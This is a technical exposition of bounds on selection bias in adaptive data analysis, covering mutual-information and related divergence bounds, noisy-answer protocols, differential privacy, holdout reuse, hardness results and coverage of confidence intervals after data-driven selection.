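Entropy falls when the data contain a clear winner. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 normal estimates with variance 1, of which 999 had true mean 0 and one had a true mean between 1 and 4, and averaged 1,000 runs at each setting. As the real signal grew stronger, the entropy of the top rank, the bound and the actual bias all went down. Numerical integration for the same set-up gives these figures:

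| True mean of the real signal | Chance that it ranks first | Entropy (nats) | Bound | True bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 6.44 | 3.59 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

A signal of two standard deviations would be noticeable in a single planned test, but the largest of 999 noise values usually exceeds its estimate. Even when the signal's estimate is the largest, it averages 3.59 instead of 2, because noise typically has to raise it above the others.

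When the signal is six standard deviations, its estimate is nearly always the largest and the bias almost disappears. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the chance of picking a different estimate, but the bound shrinks more like the square root of that chance, so it ends up more than ten times the bias.

Russo and Zou saw the same pattern in least angle regression, which builds a linear model by adding predictors one at a time, each time the one most correlated with what the model has yet to explain. They estimated the information by resampling the data and compared it with the known bias at three levels of signal. Both the information and the bias fell when the signal was stronger. Averaged over the selected predictors, both also fell when more predictors were selected, much as the top ten of a list are less inflated on average than the top one.

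This dependence on the data set is an advantage over a correction that only counts comparisons. Such a correction is the same for all four rows of the table. The drawback is that an analyst doesn't know which row applies and has to estimate the entropy from the same noisy data.

### Information that never reaches the reported value

In all these examples, the analyst ranks the estimates by the same values that are reported. If the analyst ranks them by something else, the choice can depend heavily on the data and still cause little bias.

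When a biologist filters normal markers by variance, as in the earlier example, the reported average has no bias, although the choice of one marker among 1,000 carries 6.91 nats about the data set. Putting the 6.91 nats into the formula by mistake would allow a bias of 3.72 standard errors. Russo and Zou express the general case as

I(T; φ) ≤ (1 − α) H(T),

where α is the share of the uncertainty in the choice that the data resolve beyond what the branch values already do. For variance filtering of normal data α is 1, and for picking the largest value it is 0.

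However, this protection depends on the measurements being normally distributed. Suppose the biologist measures each marker twice, and the measurements are independent exponential values with mean 1. The smaller reading has mean 1/2, and the difference between the two readings has mean 1 and is independent of the smaller reading. A marker's average is the smaller reading plus half the difference. Choosing the more variable of two markers raises the expected difference from 1 to 1.5, and the expected average from 1 to 1.25. Choosing the most variable of 1,000 markers raises the expected average to 4.24. In skewed data like these, high readings raise both the mean and the variance, so selecting markers for either one also favors the other.

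Mutual information can also come from a branch value that the analyst doesn't report. In the earlier example, the first of m values only decides which of the others to report. With 1,000 branches, the mutual information is ln 999 ≈ 6.91 nats, practically the same as for the maximum, but the bias is exactly zero. The one-coordinate divergences D_i, however, average 5.91 nats for the maximum and are all zero in this example.

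Errors that all the branches share cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a calibration fault moves all 1,000 estimates together, so that any two have a correlation of 0.9 while each still has variance 1. The shared error doesn't affect the ranking. Each branch is still equally likely to have the largest estimate, so the bound is still 3.72. But only the separate errors, with standard deviation √0.1 ≈ 0.32, contribute to the bias, which is 1.02. An analyst who knows how the errors are correlated can lower the bound to 1.18 by applying it to the separate errors alone. Real gene activities are strongly correlated, so the 0.11 for Alice's best gene is probably also too high.

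### When rare large values decide the winner

The bound was conservative in the examples above, but it can fail if someone replaces the sub-Gaussian parameter σ with an ordinary standard deviation.

An analyst observes 100 independent variables, each equal to 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, and reports the largest value, breaking ties at random. Each variable has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.995. At least one variable equals 10 with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634, so the reported value averages 6.34 and the bias is about 6.2. The choice among 100 variables carries at most ln 100 nats, so the formula with the standard deviation in place of σ would give a bound of 0.995 × √(2 ln 100) ≈ 3.02, which is less than half the true bias.

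The proper sub-Gaussian parameter of these variables is 3.27, more than three times the standard deviation. Because of the ties, the choice carries only 2.70 nats of information, and the correct bound is 7.59. The theorem holds, but applying it requires knowing how rare and how large the extreme values are. With 10,000 variables, each equal to 100 with probability 0.0001, the standard deviation is about 1 and the bias is 63, but the formula with the standard deviation gives a bound of only 4.3. So no bound based on the variance alone can grow as slowly as √(ln m).

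### A bound that needs only a variance

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that does work with the variance. Let Q be the law of φ_i before selection and P its law given T = i, and let r be the ratio of P's density to Q's. Then the average error on branch i is

Δ_i = E_Q[(φ_i − μ_i) r] = E_Q[(φ_i − μ_i)(r − 1)],

where subtracting 1 from r changes nothing because φ_i − μ_i averages zero under Q. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the size of the last expression by the standard deviation of φ_i times √E_Q[(r − 1)²]. The quantity under the root is the *chi-squared divergence* of P from Q. Averaging over the branches as in the proof for mutual information gives

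|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ s √(I_χ²(T; φ)),

where s is the largest standard deviation among the branches and I_χ² is the chi-squared counterpart of mutual information, with the KL divergence replaced by the chi-squared one. No exponential moment appears anywhere.

For m branches, I_χ² is at most m − 1. By Bayes' rule, the ratio r of the law of all the branch values given T = i to their original law equals P(T = i | φ)/P(T = i), which is at most 1/P(T = i). Substituting this bound for one factor of r in the average of r² shows that the average is at most m. The bias is therefore at most s√(m − 1), or 9.9 in the example with 100 variables. Ties in that example lower I_χ² to 48.1 and the bound to 6.90, while the true bias is 6.24.

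Jiao and colleagues derived this as one member of a family. If the errors have a finite moment of order β > 1, Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz:

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ s_β I_α(T; φ)^(1/α), with 1/α + 1/β = 1.

Here s_β is the largest value of (E|φ_i − μ_i|^β)^(1/β) among the branches, and I_α averages |r − 1|^α, whereas the chi-squared measure averages (r − 1)². For β of 2 or more, the right side is at most 2^(1/α) s_β m^(1/β). The bias can thus grow like the square root of the number of branches with two moments, and like the fourth root with four. For normal variables, which have all moments, setting β = 2 ln m makes the bound grow like √(2 ln m) again, with an extra factor of about two.

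The power of m is close to the best possible. Jiao and colleagues took independent variables whose tails fall like 1/(x^β (ln x)^c) with c > 1, just fast enough for the moment of order β to exist. They showed with extreme-value theory that the maximum of m such variables grows like m^(1/β), apart from a logarithmic factor. They concluded that mutual information is "not fundamental" to selection bias and that the right measure of dependence changes with the tails.

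### Separating the selection rule from the data

Computing I_χ² requires the joint law of the choice and the branch values, as computing mutual information does. Issa and Gastpar (2018), in *Computable Bounds on the Exploration Bias*, looked for measures that describe the selection rule by itself, so that one can compare rules without knowing the distribution of the data. One of them, as Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, define it, becomes for a selector

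J_∞ = ½ Σ_i (max_φ P(T = i | φ) − min_φ P(T = i | φ)).

It adds up how far the data can move the probability of choosing each branch. The bound is

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ J_∞ · max_i E|φ_i − μ_i|.

The bias is the sum over branches i of E[(φ_i − μ_i) P(T = i | φ)]. Because φ_i − μ_i has mean zero, subtracting a constant from the probability leaves each term unchanged. If that constant is the midpoint of the probability's range, the difference is at most half the range's width in absolute value.

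A rule that reports the maximum can raise any branch's probability of being reported from 0 to 1, so J_∞ = m/2. Choosing at random among the top m₀ branches gives J_∞ = m/(2m₀). An analyst who reports the maximum with probability ε and a uniformly random branch otherwise has J_∞ = εm/2, which scales with ε exactly as the bias does. These values depend only on the selection rule, and the data affect the bound only through their mean absolute deviation.

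The table gives the three measures for the maximum of 1,000 standard normals and for the maximum of the 100 variables that occasionally equal 10.

| | 1,000 standard normals | 100 variables, each 10 with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| True bias | 3.24 | 6.24 |
| Mutual information, with the sub-Gaussian parameter | 3.72 | 7.59 |
| Chi-squared information, with the standard deviation | 31.6 | 6.90 |
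| J_∞, with the mean absolute deviation | 399 | 9.90 |

For normal estimates, only the mutual information bound is useful. The other two must allow for rare, very large values that normal variables don't produce. When such values do occur, all three bounds are roughly the right size, and the chi-squared bound is the closest. An analyst who is sure the tails are light therefore gets a much looser bound by using one designed for heavy tails.

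### Bounded information with growing bias

Some variables have finite moments of every order but no finite exponential moment. One example is the square of an exponential waiting time, which exceeds x with probability exp(−√x). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tails of the form exp(−x^θ), called Weibull tails. The squared waiting time has θ = 1/2, and the proofs based on the Donsker–Varadhan formula don't work for any θ below 1.

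Their counterexample is a selector that reports the largest of m such variables with probability c/ln m, for a constant c, and a uniformly random one otherwise. Its mutual information tends to c as m grows, but the maximum grows like (ln m)^(1/θ). Since the selector reports the maximum with probability c/ln m, the bias grows like (ln m)^(1/θ − 1), without limit. With squared waiting times and c = 1, going from a thousand branches to a million raises the information only from 0.59 to 0.74 nats, but raises the bias from 8.1 to 15.0. So no function of the mutual information alone can bound the bias for all m in this case.

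The failure comes from how the KL divergence weighs the ratio r. Singling out the best of m branches multiplies its probability by up to m. The KL divergence charges only ln m for this, weighted by how often it happens, so a rule that does it rarely pays little. Zhang and colleagues turn instead to the *Rényi divergence* of order α > 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_Q[r^α],

which raises the ratio to a power before averaging and so charges more for rare large ratios. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. In the example with squared waiting times, the order-2 information climbs from 3.1 to 8.6 as the branches go from a thousand to a million, so it registers the growing risk that mutual information misses.

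Their replacement theorem, applied to the errors φ_i − μ_i, is

E|φ_T − μ_T| ≤ K (2^(1/θ) (I_α + C)^(1/θ) + 2).

Here I_α is the Rényi version of mutual information, C depends on α and θ, and K is the smallest scale for which E[exp((|φ_i − μ_i|/K)^θ)] ≤ 2 on every branch. With m branches, the order-2 information is at most ln m, so the bound grows like (ln m)^(1/θ), which is the true growth rate of the maximum.

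The constants are much less satisfactory. C and the final 2 remain even when the choice is independent of the data, so the theorem cannot show that a harmless selection rule is nearly unbiased. Zhang and colleagues also tried a selector that picks a direction on a circle, with θ = 1/2. The choice ranges over a continuum and has infinite information of either kind. Grouping nearby directions into finitely many cells, on finer and finer scales, gives a finite bound, but it was about 71 for a quantity whose true size was at most 0.18.

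## An analyst who asks many questions of one data set

In most of the examples so far, the analyst looked at the data once and then chose. In practice, people compute an average, notice something odd, compute another, and only later decide what to report. Someone who edits a language-model prompt over several rounds, checking its score on the same examples each time, works the same way. Nobody can write down the selection rule for this process in advance. We can still bound the bias, because the analyst learns about the data only through the answers, and each answer carries a limited amount of information.

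### Adding up the cost of the answers

In Russo and Zou's model, the analyst names a branch T_j at step j and receives an answer Y_j, which is either the branch's value or a distorted version of it. The choice of T_j may depend on the history of earlier questions and answers, H_{j−1} = (T_1, Y_1, …, T_{j−1}, Y_{j−1}), and on coin tosses, but the analyst has no other access to the data. After k answers, the analyst uses the whole history H_k to choose the branch to report, T_{k+1}.

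The *composition lemma* bounds the information in that last choice by a sum with one term per answer:

I(T_{k+1}; φ) ≤ I(H_k; φ) = Σ_j I(Y_j; φ_{T_j} | H_{j−1}, T_j), with j running from 1 to k.

The inequality follows from the data-processing inequality, since the last choice depends on the branch values only through the history. For the equality, the chain rule splits I(H_k; φ) into one term for each pair (T_j, Y_j), given the history before it. Each term splits again into one for the question T_j and one for the answer Y_j. The question term is zero because the analyst chose T_j using only the history and coin tosses. The answer depends only on the value of the chosen branch and fresh noise, so given that value, it provides no further information about the other branches. The remaining terms are those in the sum.

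Russo and Zou suggest treating the sum as an *information budget*. The analyst chooses a tolerable bias, converts it into nats, and stops when the answers have used them up. Suppose each branch value is an average over n = 10,000 records, and single records are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. To keep the bias within 0.05σ, the analyst needs σ√(2I/n) ≤ 0.05σ, which gives a budget of 12.5 nats. Each yes-or-no answer adds at most ln 2 nats, so the budget allows 18 of them. An exact answer about a continuous quantity can add infinitely many nats, so a single one can exceed the budget.

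### Adding noise to every answer

Noise makes answers much cheaper. If X is normal with variance s², and W is independent normal noise with variance w², then

I(X; X + W) = ½ ln(1 + s²/w²) ≤ s²/(2w²).

Suppose the branch values are jointly normal, each with variance σ²/n. If we add noise with 100 times that variance (a standard deviation of 0.1σ) to each answer, the answer reveals at most 0.005 nats of information, so the limit of 12.5 nats allows 2,500 answers.

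In Russo and Zou's Gaussian protocol, the noise grows as the questions accumulate. Answer j gets noise with variance σ²√j/n. Earlier answers can only reduce the variance of a jointly normal branch value, so answer j costs at most 1/(2√j) nats whatever the analyst asks. The sum of 1/(2√j) over k answers is at most √k, and the bias bound becomes

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2√k/n) = √2 σk^(1/4)/√n.

With 10,000 records and 10,000 questions, this is about 0.14σ. The noise on the next answer has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. Replacing σ with σ/√n in the earlier bound on the average absolute error, σ(1 + √(2I)), and adding the mean size of the noise gives an upper bound of 0.23σ on the average error of that answer.

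The growth rate k^(1/4) comes from balancing noise against bias. If the analyst knows k beforehand and every answer gets noise with variance ω²/n, the noise has size ω/√n and the bias bound is σ²√k/(ω√n). Increasing ω raises the noise and lowers the bias bound, and the two are equal at ω = σk^(1/4). Letting the noise variance on the jth answer grow like √j gives the same rate without fixing k in advance, and keeps the early answers more accurate.

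The analyst only has to add noise during exploration. The bias bound applies to the exact value of the last branch, so the analyst can report that value without noise, provided no later question depends on it. Particle physicists do something similar in *blind analysis*, where they decide what to report using deliberately distorted data and use the raw data only for the final number.

### What exact answers give away

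If no noise is added to the answers, two questions can be enough to ruin an analysis. In *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith (2017) imagines that the answer to the first question encodes every record in its last digits. The second question then assigns 1 to those records and 0 to all others. The average of these values is 1 in the data set but close to 0 in a large and varied population.

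More natural questions lead to the same result, only more slowly. Russo and Zou give an example in which each of n people has k measurements, all independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The analyst asks for the average of each measurement and receives the exact values a_1, …, a_k. The last question is about a combined score that weights measurement i by

a_i/√(a_1² + … + a_k²).

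The squares of the weights add up to 1. If the analyst had fixed such weights in advance, the average score would have mean 0 and standard deviation σ/√n. With weights taken from the data, the average score equals √(a_1² + … + a_k²), which is close to σ√(k/n). For n = k = 10,000 this is σ, or 100 standard errors, although the true mean of every possible score is 0.

The analyst doesn't need the exact values to produce a bias. If the analyst learns only whether each average is positive or negative, weights of ±1/√k still produce a bias of σ√(2k/(πn)), or 0.80σ. Under the Gaussian protocol, the analyst does best by multiplying answer j by 1/(1 + √j) to allow for its noise and using the results as weights, which produces a bias of only 0.138σ.

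| Answers to 10,000 questions about 10,000 records | Information (nats) | Bound on the bias | Bias from the weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | infinite | none | 1.00σ |
| Signs only | 6,931 | 1.18σ | 0.80σ |
| Noise variance σ²√j/n | at most 100 | 0.141σ | 0.138σ |

In the last row, the bound is within 3 per cent of what a simple strategy achieves, so no other strategy could do much better.

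Splitting the data into k parts and answering each question from a new part removes the dependence. But if there are as many questions as records, each answer uses a single record and has an error of about σ. Smith notes that the number of records needed grows at least in proportion to k for both exact answers and data splitting, but only roughly as √k for noisy answers.

### Differential privacy

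The Gaussian protocol relies on the branch values being jointly normal. With other distributions, some histories can make a branch value more uncertain than it was at the start, and an analyst could seek out such branches. *Differential privacy*, a condition that computer scientists developed to protect the people in a data set, avoids this problem by limiting the influence of each record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of outputs,

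P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

When δ is 0, replacing one record changes the log probability of any output by at most ε, so the KL divergence between the two output distributions is at most ε²/2. If the n records are independent, the chain rule splits the mutual information between an answer and the data set into one term per record, each at most ε²/2. An answer therefore gives at most nε²/2 nats of information about the data set. For k answers, each differentially private with the same ε, the total is at most knε²/2 nats, even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

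A *statistical query* is a question about the population average of some function with values between 0 and 1. Replacing one record moves the sample average by at most 1/n, so the answer can be made private by adding Laplace noise of scale 1/(nε), whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. With n = k = 10,000 and ε = 0.0017, the answers together reveal at most about 141 nats about the data. The bias bound and the standard deviation of the noise are then both 0.084. The error scales as k^(1/4)/√n, as in the Gaussian protocol, but here the records need only be independent.

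Smith describes two properties that make privacy convenient for this purpose. Anything computed from a private output alone is also private, so the analyst's reasoning between questions needs no separate treatment. Privacy also degrades slowly, since k steps with parameter ε behave roughly like one step with parameter ε√k. A further theorem turns privacy into a guarantee that all the answers are accurate at once with high probability, which a bound on average bias cannot do. (Max-information, a stricter relative of mutual information, serves the same purpose for p-values.)

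### A holdout set for repeated use

Analysts often set some records aside as a *holdout set*, explore the rest (the *training set*), and check their findings on the holdout. The first check is unbiased, but later checks are biased if its result influences what the analyst tries next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, presents an algorithm called Thresholdout that allows many checks of the same holdout.

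For each question, Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst already had that number and learns only that the holdout average is close to it. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget of B such answers. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering. The number of questions can be exponential in the size of the holdout, so long as the number that overfit grows no faster than about the square of that size.

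The mutual information bound helps explain why a holdout can confirm many answers with little added bias. Suppose a holdout gives only "agrees" or "fails" for each of m questions and shuts down after B failures. The analyst can see at most about m^B patterns of answers, so the answers carry at most about B ln m nats of information about the holdout. With a million questions and ten failures, that is 138 nats, while a million unrestricted yes-or-no answers could carry 693,000. For averages of values between 0 and 1 over 10,000 holdout records, 138 nats limit the bias to 0.083. Dwork and colleagues use the same counting argument for a second algorithm, SparseValidate.

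One experiment tested Thresholdout on pure noise. Each of 20,000 records had 10,000 independent normal attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. The analyst split the records equally into training and holdout sets. An attribute qualified if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was stronger than a threshold in both. The analyst kept the qualifying attributes with the strongest correlations and built a classifier from the signs of those correlations. With 500 attributes, this classifier averaged more than 63 per cent accuracy on both sets over 100 runs.

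Each attribute contributes very little to the 63 per cent accuracy. With 10,000 records, a chance correlation with the label has a standard error of 0.01. An average holdout correlation of only about 0.015 across the 500 attributes is enough to produce that accuracy, because their small chance advantages add up in the combined score. When the analyst consulted the holdout through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, the classifier no longer overfitted to it. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 0.04, because the algorithm treats smaller differences between the training and holdout sets as agreement.

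### Answers from a few random records

Even without added noise, an answer reveals little if it depends on only a few records that the analyst didn't choose. Blanc (2024), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, considers questions that look at w randomly drawn records and return one of r possible values. If the n records in the data set are independent, the answers have at most

(4/n) E[Σ w_j(r_j − 1)]

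nats of information about them, where the sum runs over the questions and the analyst may choose w_j and r_j as the work proceeds.

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question about one random record. Let p be the share of records for which the answer is yes. Someone who knows only a random half of the data set can estimate p from that half, with a typical error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). Call the estimate q. The KL divergence between a yes-or-no answer with probability p and one with probability q is about (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), which averages to the order of 1/n. Half the records therefore predict the answer almost as well as all of them do, which leaves little for the answer to reveal about the other half. (When p is close to 0 or 1, the proof mixes a small chance of a random answer into the prediction, to keep the divergence finite.)

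Earlier answers complicate the argument because they can make the records dependent on one another. Blanc handles this by tracking how unpredictable one random half of the data remains when the other half is known, and showing that each answer reduces that unpredictability only slightly. The records must be independent at the start. If they were instead all 0 or all 1, with equal probability, a single randomly drawn record would reveal the entire data set.

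To answer a statistical query this way, the analyst draws v records, turns each record's value into a random vote of 0 or 1 with that value as the probability of a 1, and averages the votes. For 10,000 questions about 10,000 records, a good choice is about 35 votes per question. The information is then at most 140 nats, the bias is at most 0.084, and the sampling error of an answer has a standard deviation of at most 0.085. These figures are nearly the same as for Laplace noise, but this method doesn't require designing a noise distribution. It also extends to answers that are categories, where it is unclear what adding noise would mean.

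Differential privacy alone cannot explain this result. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" for exactly one of the n records. A random draw gives "yes" with probability 1/n, but replacing that record can make "yes" impossible. No finite ε covers this change, so δ must be at least 1/n, and the standard privacy theorems then allow only about n questions. Blanc's argument averages over which records are missing, so it weights the effect of losing that one record by how often it is missing. This raises the limit to about n² questions.

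### The limit on adaptive questions

When the analyst fixes the questions in advance, sample averages can answer exponentially many of them accurately. When the questions are adaptive, the methods above stop working at about n². *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer much more than n³ adaptive statistical queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to the order of n². Both results assume, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. They also require records with enough attributes that the number of possible records grows faster than any power of n.

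The proofs construct an analyst who works out which records are in the data set. They use *fingerprinting codes*, which film distributors could use to trace pirates. Each customer's copy has its own pattern of marks, and if a group mixes its copies to make a pirated one, the marks still give evidence of who took part. Here, possible records take the place of customers. Each question assigns a 0 or 1 to every possible record, encrypted so that the algorithm can read only the values for records it holds. Accurate answers gradually reveal which records those are. The analyst then asks a question on which the data set is unlike the population, and the algorithm answers wrongly.

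Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² questions to identify one record and must start again for the next. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive fingerprinting code, which excludes each record once it is identified and continues tracing the rest, so about n² questions identify nearly all the records. For records with about n² binary attributes, they prove the same limit of about n² questions without the cryptographic assumption, even for algorithms with unlimited computing time.

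These results left open how the error must grow below the limit. Noise and subsampling need about √k/α² records to answer k questions with error α, while the lower bounds required only about √k/α + 1/α². Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave an algorithm that closes this gap up to logarithmic factors in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, and they verified its guarantee in the proof assistant Lean. For a million questions and an error of 0.01, the number of records needed falls from 10 million to 110,000, ignoring the logarithmic factors, which may be large.

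The improvement comes from no longer using the sample average as the target. Smith reports that any method whose answers stay close to both the sample average and the population average must have an error of order k^(1/4)/√n, the rate of the Gaussian protocol. Gribelyuk and colleagues prove that, if the answers are private enough, some nearly equal weighting of the records gives accurate averages for every question the analyst asked. The algorithm searches for these weights by dividing the records into blocks and comparing each block's weighted average with that of the next. When the two averages differ too much, it adjusts the blocks' weights to bring them closer together, except in the last block, where the weights stay equal. Each adjustment brings the weights measurably closer to good ones, which limits the number of adjustments. Later blocks need fewer adjustments, so the algorithm can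 apply stricter privacy protection to them without using more records.

All the methods that can answer n² questions from any analyst use randomness. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that this randomness is necessary. An analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic algorithm err by more than 0.1 within about n ln n questions. The analyst simulates the algorithm on every data set that fits the answers so far, finds a question whose answer will rule out a constant fraction of them, and repeats this until only the true data set is left. If the algorithm has b random bits, the attack needs about b more questions. Against analysts with ordinary computing power, a deterministic algorithm can still answer n² questions by extracting a few random bits from the data and stretching them with a pseudorandom generator.

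Dependence among the records lowers the limit further. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) examines correlated data. Cohen and colleagues report that even randomised algorithms can answer only about n adaptive questions on such data under natural conditions. Time series and network data can be correlated in this way, so the n² figure should not be applied to them.

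### Are ordinary analysts this dangerous?

The analyst in the hardness proofs knows the true distribution, hides secrets in it and tries to make the algorithm fail, whereas real analysts are trying to learn the distribution and avoid misleading themselves. Russo and Zou make this objection to worst-case guarantees, including those from differential privacy, and call such guarantees potentially conservative. A bound based on the information that a particular analyst uses can be much lower.

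Cohen and colleagues describe earlier work by Nissim and others that partly answers this objection. In that work, one party chooses the distribution and another asks the questions, so the questioner has no secret knowledge of the distribution. Answering more than about n² questions is still hard. But the result assumes a hostile questioner, and it doesn't show that ordinary work comes close to the limit.

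Smith describes an analyst who asks how well each of k − 1 yes-or-no features predicts a label, then combines the features that did better than chance by majority vote. If the data are random and the analyst receives exact answers, the classifier's reported success rate is 55 per cent when k is a tenth of n and 67 per cent when k equals n, although its true rate is 50 per cent. The analyst has no hostile intent and follows a routine that many people would consider sensible.

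The same example supports the objection, because the analyst adapts only once. The first k − 1 questions could have been fixed in advance, and only the last depends on the answers. Smith cites an algorithm whose error is of order √(r ln k/n) when the questions fall into r rounds, with each round depending only on earlier ones. The algorithm doesn't require the round boundaries as input. Two rounds are enough to make random labels look predictable when the answers are exact, but with this algorithm they raise the error by only a constant factor over questions fixed in advance. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) proposes estimating the number of rounds from the analyst's program, so that an error bound is available before anyone runs it.

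## Confidence intervals after a search whose rule is unknown

A procedure for 95 per cent confidence intervals captures the true value in 95 per cent of data sets, provided the analyst chose the quantity beforehand. If the analyst chose it by searching the same data, the coverage can be far lower. Statisticians can correct for the selection rule if they can write it down. If they can't, mutual information still bounds the probability that the interval misses the true value, because that probability is the average of a variable that equals 1 when the interval misses and 0 when it doesn't.

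### The leakage bound

Let θ_i be the true quantity that branch i concerns, and let the branch value φ_i be 1 if the interval for θ_i misses it and 0 otherwise. For a branch fixed in advance, the mean μ_i is the probability of a miss, which is at most α (0.05 for a 95 per cent interval). The reported interval therefore misses with probability at most α plus the selection bias E[φ_T − μ_T]. Every φ_i lies between 0 and 1, so it is sub-Gaussian with σ at most 1/2, and the earlier bound σ√(2I) gives

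P(the interval for θ_T misses) ≤ α + √(I(T; D)/2),

where D is the data set used for the interval.

Banerjee (2026), in *A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection*, proves this by a route with a sharper intermediate step. The *total variation distance* between two laws is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Let E_i be the set of data sets on which the interval for θ_i misses, and d_i the total variation distance between the law of D given T = i and the law of D. Then

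P(D ∈ E_i | T = i) ≤ P(D ∈ E_i) + d_i ≤ α + d_i.

Averaging over the branches shows that the miss probability is at most α + E[d_T]. By Pinsker's inequality, d_i is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the same two laws, and Jensen's inequality then gives E[d_T] ≤ √(I/2). The proof uses only the joint law of T and D, so the bound holds whether the selector is software, a committee or a person acting on intuition.

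A three-point example attains the total variation bound. The data take the value a_0 with probability α, a_1 with probability α, and b otherwise. The interval for branch 0 misses only on a_0, and the interval for branch 1 only on a_1. The selector picks branch 0 on a_0 and branch 1 on a_1, and tosses a fair coin on b. Each interval alone misses with probability α, but the reported one misses with probability 2α. Learning that T = 0 raises the probability of a_0 from α to 2α and lowers that of a_1 to zero. This is a total variation distance of α, so the bound is also 2α. Banerjee's version has a selector that favours the failing branch to an adjustable degree. The mutual information bound is looser here. With α = 0.05, the mutual information between the choice and the data is 0.069 nats, which allows an extra miss probability of 0.19 instead of 0.05. Banerjee warns that these intervals are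 contrived to miss exactly where the selector is certain to choose them, and shouldn't be taken as a model of ordinary intervals.

### Fifty means that are all zero

Banerjee also simulated a more ordinary search, using 400 records that each hold 50 independent standard normal measurements, so every true mean is 0. The selector picks the measurement with the largest sample mean, and the analyst reports the usual 95 per cent interval, which extends 1.96/√400 = 0.098 on either side of that mean. In the noisy designs, the selector sees each sample mean with independent normal noise added, but the analyst still computes the interval from the exact data. In the split design, the selector uses half the records to choose the measurement, and the analyst computes the interval from the other half.

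The table shows the coverage over 10,000 runs and the extra non-coverage that the information bound allows. The last column shows the chance that the selector finds a true mean of 0.2, or four standard errors, from a separate calculation in which one of the 50 means has that value.

| How the analyst selects | Coverage | Extra non-coverage allowed by the bound | Chance of finding a true mean of 0.2 |
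|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, no noise | 0.28 | over 1 | 94% |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 9% |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 5% |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 3% |
| Split sample | 0.95 | 0 | 70% |

When we use the same data to select the largest of the 50 sample means and to compute its interval, the interval covers 0 only if that mean is below 0.098. Each sample mean is below 0.098 with probability 0.975, so all 50 are below it with probability 0.975⁵⁰ ≈ 0.28.

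When the noise has standard deviation 0.25, the bound follows from the formula for a noisy normal value. Each sample mean has variance 0.0025 and the noise has variance 0.0625, so the 50 noisy means carry 50 × ½ ln(1.04) ≈ 0.98 nats of information about the data. The bound on the loss of coverage is the square root of half that, or 0.70. The actual loss is about 0.02, so the bound is about 35 times too large.

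Part of the gap arises because 0.98 nats is the information in all 50 noisy means, while the selector outputs only the index of the largest. That index carries roughly 0.1 nats, which would lower the bound to about 0.22. The rest arises mostly because the bound must hold for every event, including the one whose probability changes most. Selection raises the reported mean by about 0.44 standard errors on average. A shift of that size changes the probability of some central events by about 0.17, but changes the probability of landing more than 1.96 standard errors from zero by only 0.02.

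Banerjee says that the bound isn't meant to be numerically sharp here and presents it as a tool for designing studies. Even in design, guaranteeing a coverage loss of at most 0.02 limits the choice to 0.0008 nats of information, and the Gaussian formula then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 8.8, or 177 standard errors. A selector with that much noise picks almost at random. The last column shows that noise of 0.25 already ruins the search, so most of the recovered coverage comes from no longer finding anything. A split sample gives full coverage and keeps much more of the ability to find a real effect.

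Starting from a stricter interval doesn't help either, because the term √(I/2) does not depend on α. When this term is 0.70, even an interval that almost never misses has no useful guarantee after the search.

### Why average information controls rare events weakly

A better inequality for small α compares two probabilities of a miss: p, the actual one, and γ, the one that would hold if T were independent of D. Recording only whether the interval missed, and discarding everything else about T and D, cannot increase the KL divergence between the dependent and independent cases. Hence

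p ln(p/γ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − γ)) ≤ I(T; D).

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, use a simpler consequence, which in nats reads

p ≤ (I + ln 2)/ln(1/γ).

The bound shrinks with γ, but only logarithmically. If the choice carries one nat of information about the data, intervals that each miss once in a million data sets could still miss 12 per cent of the time after selection.

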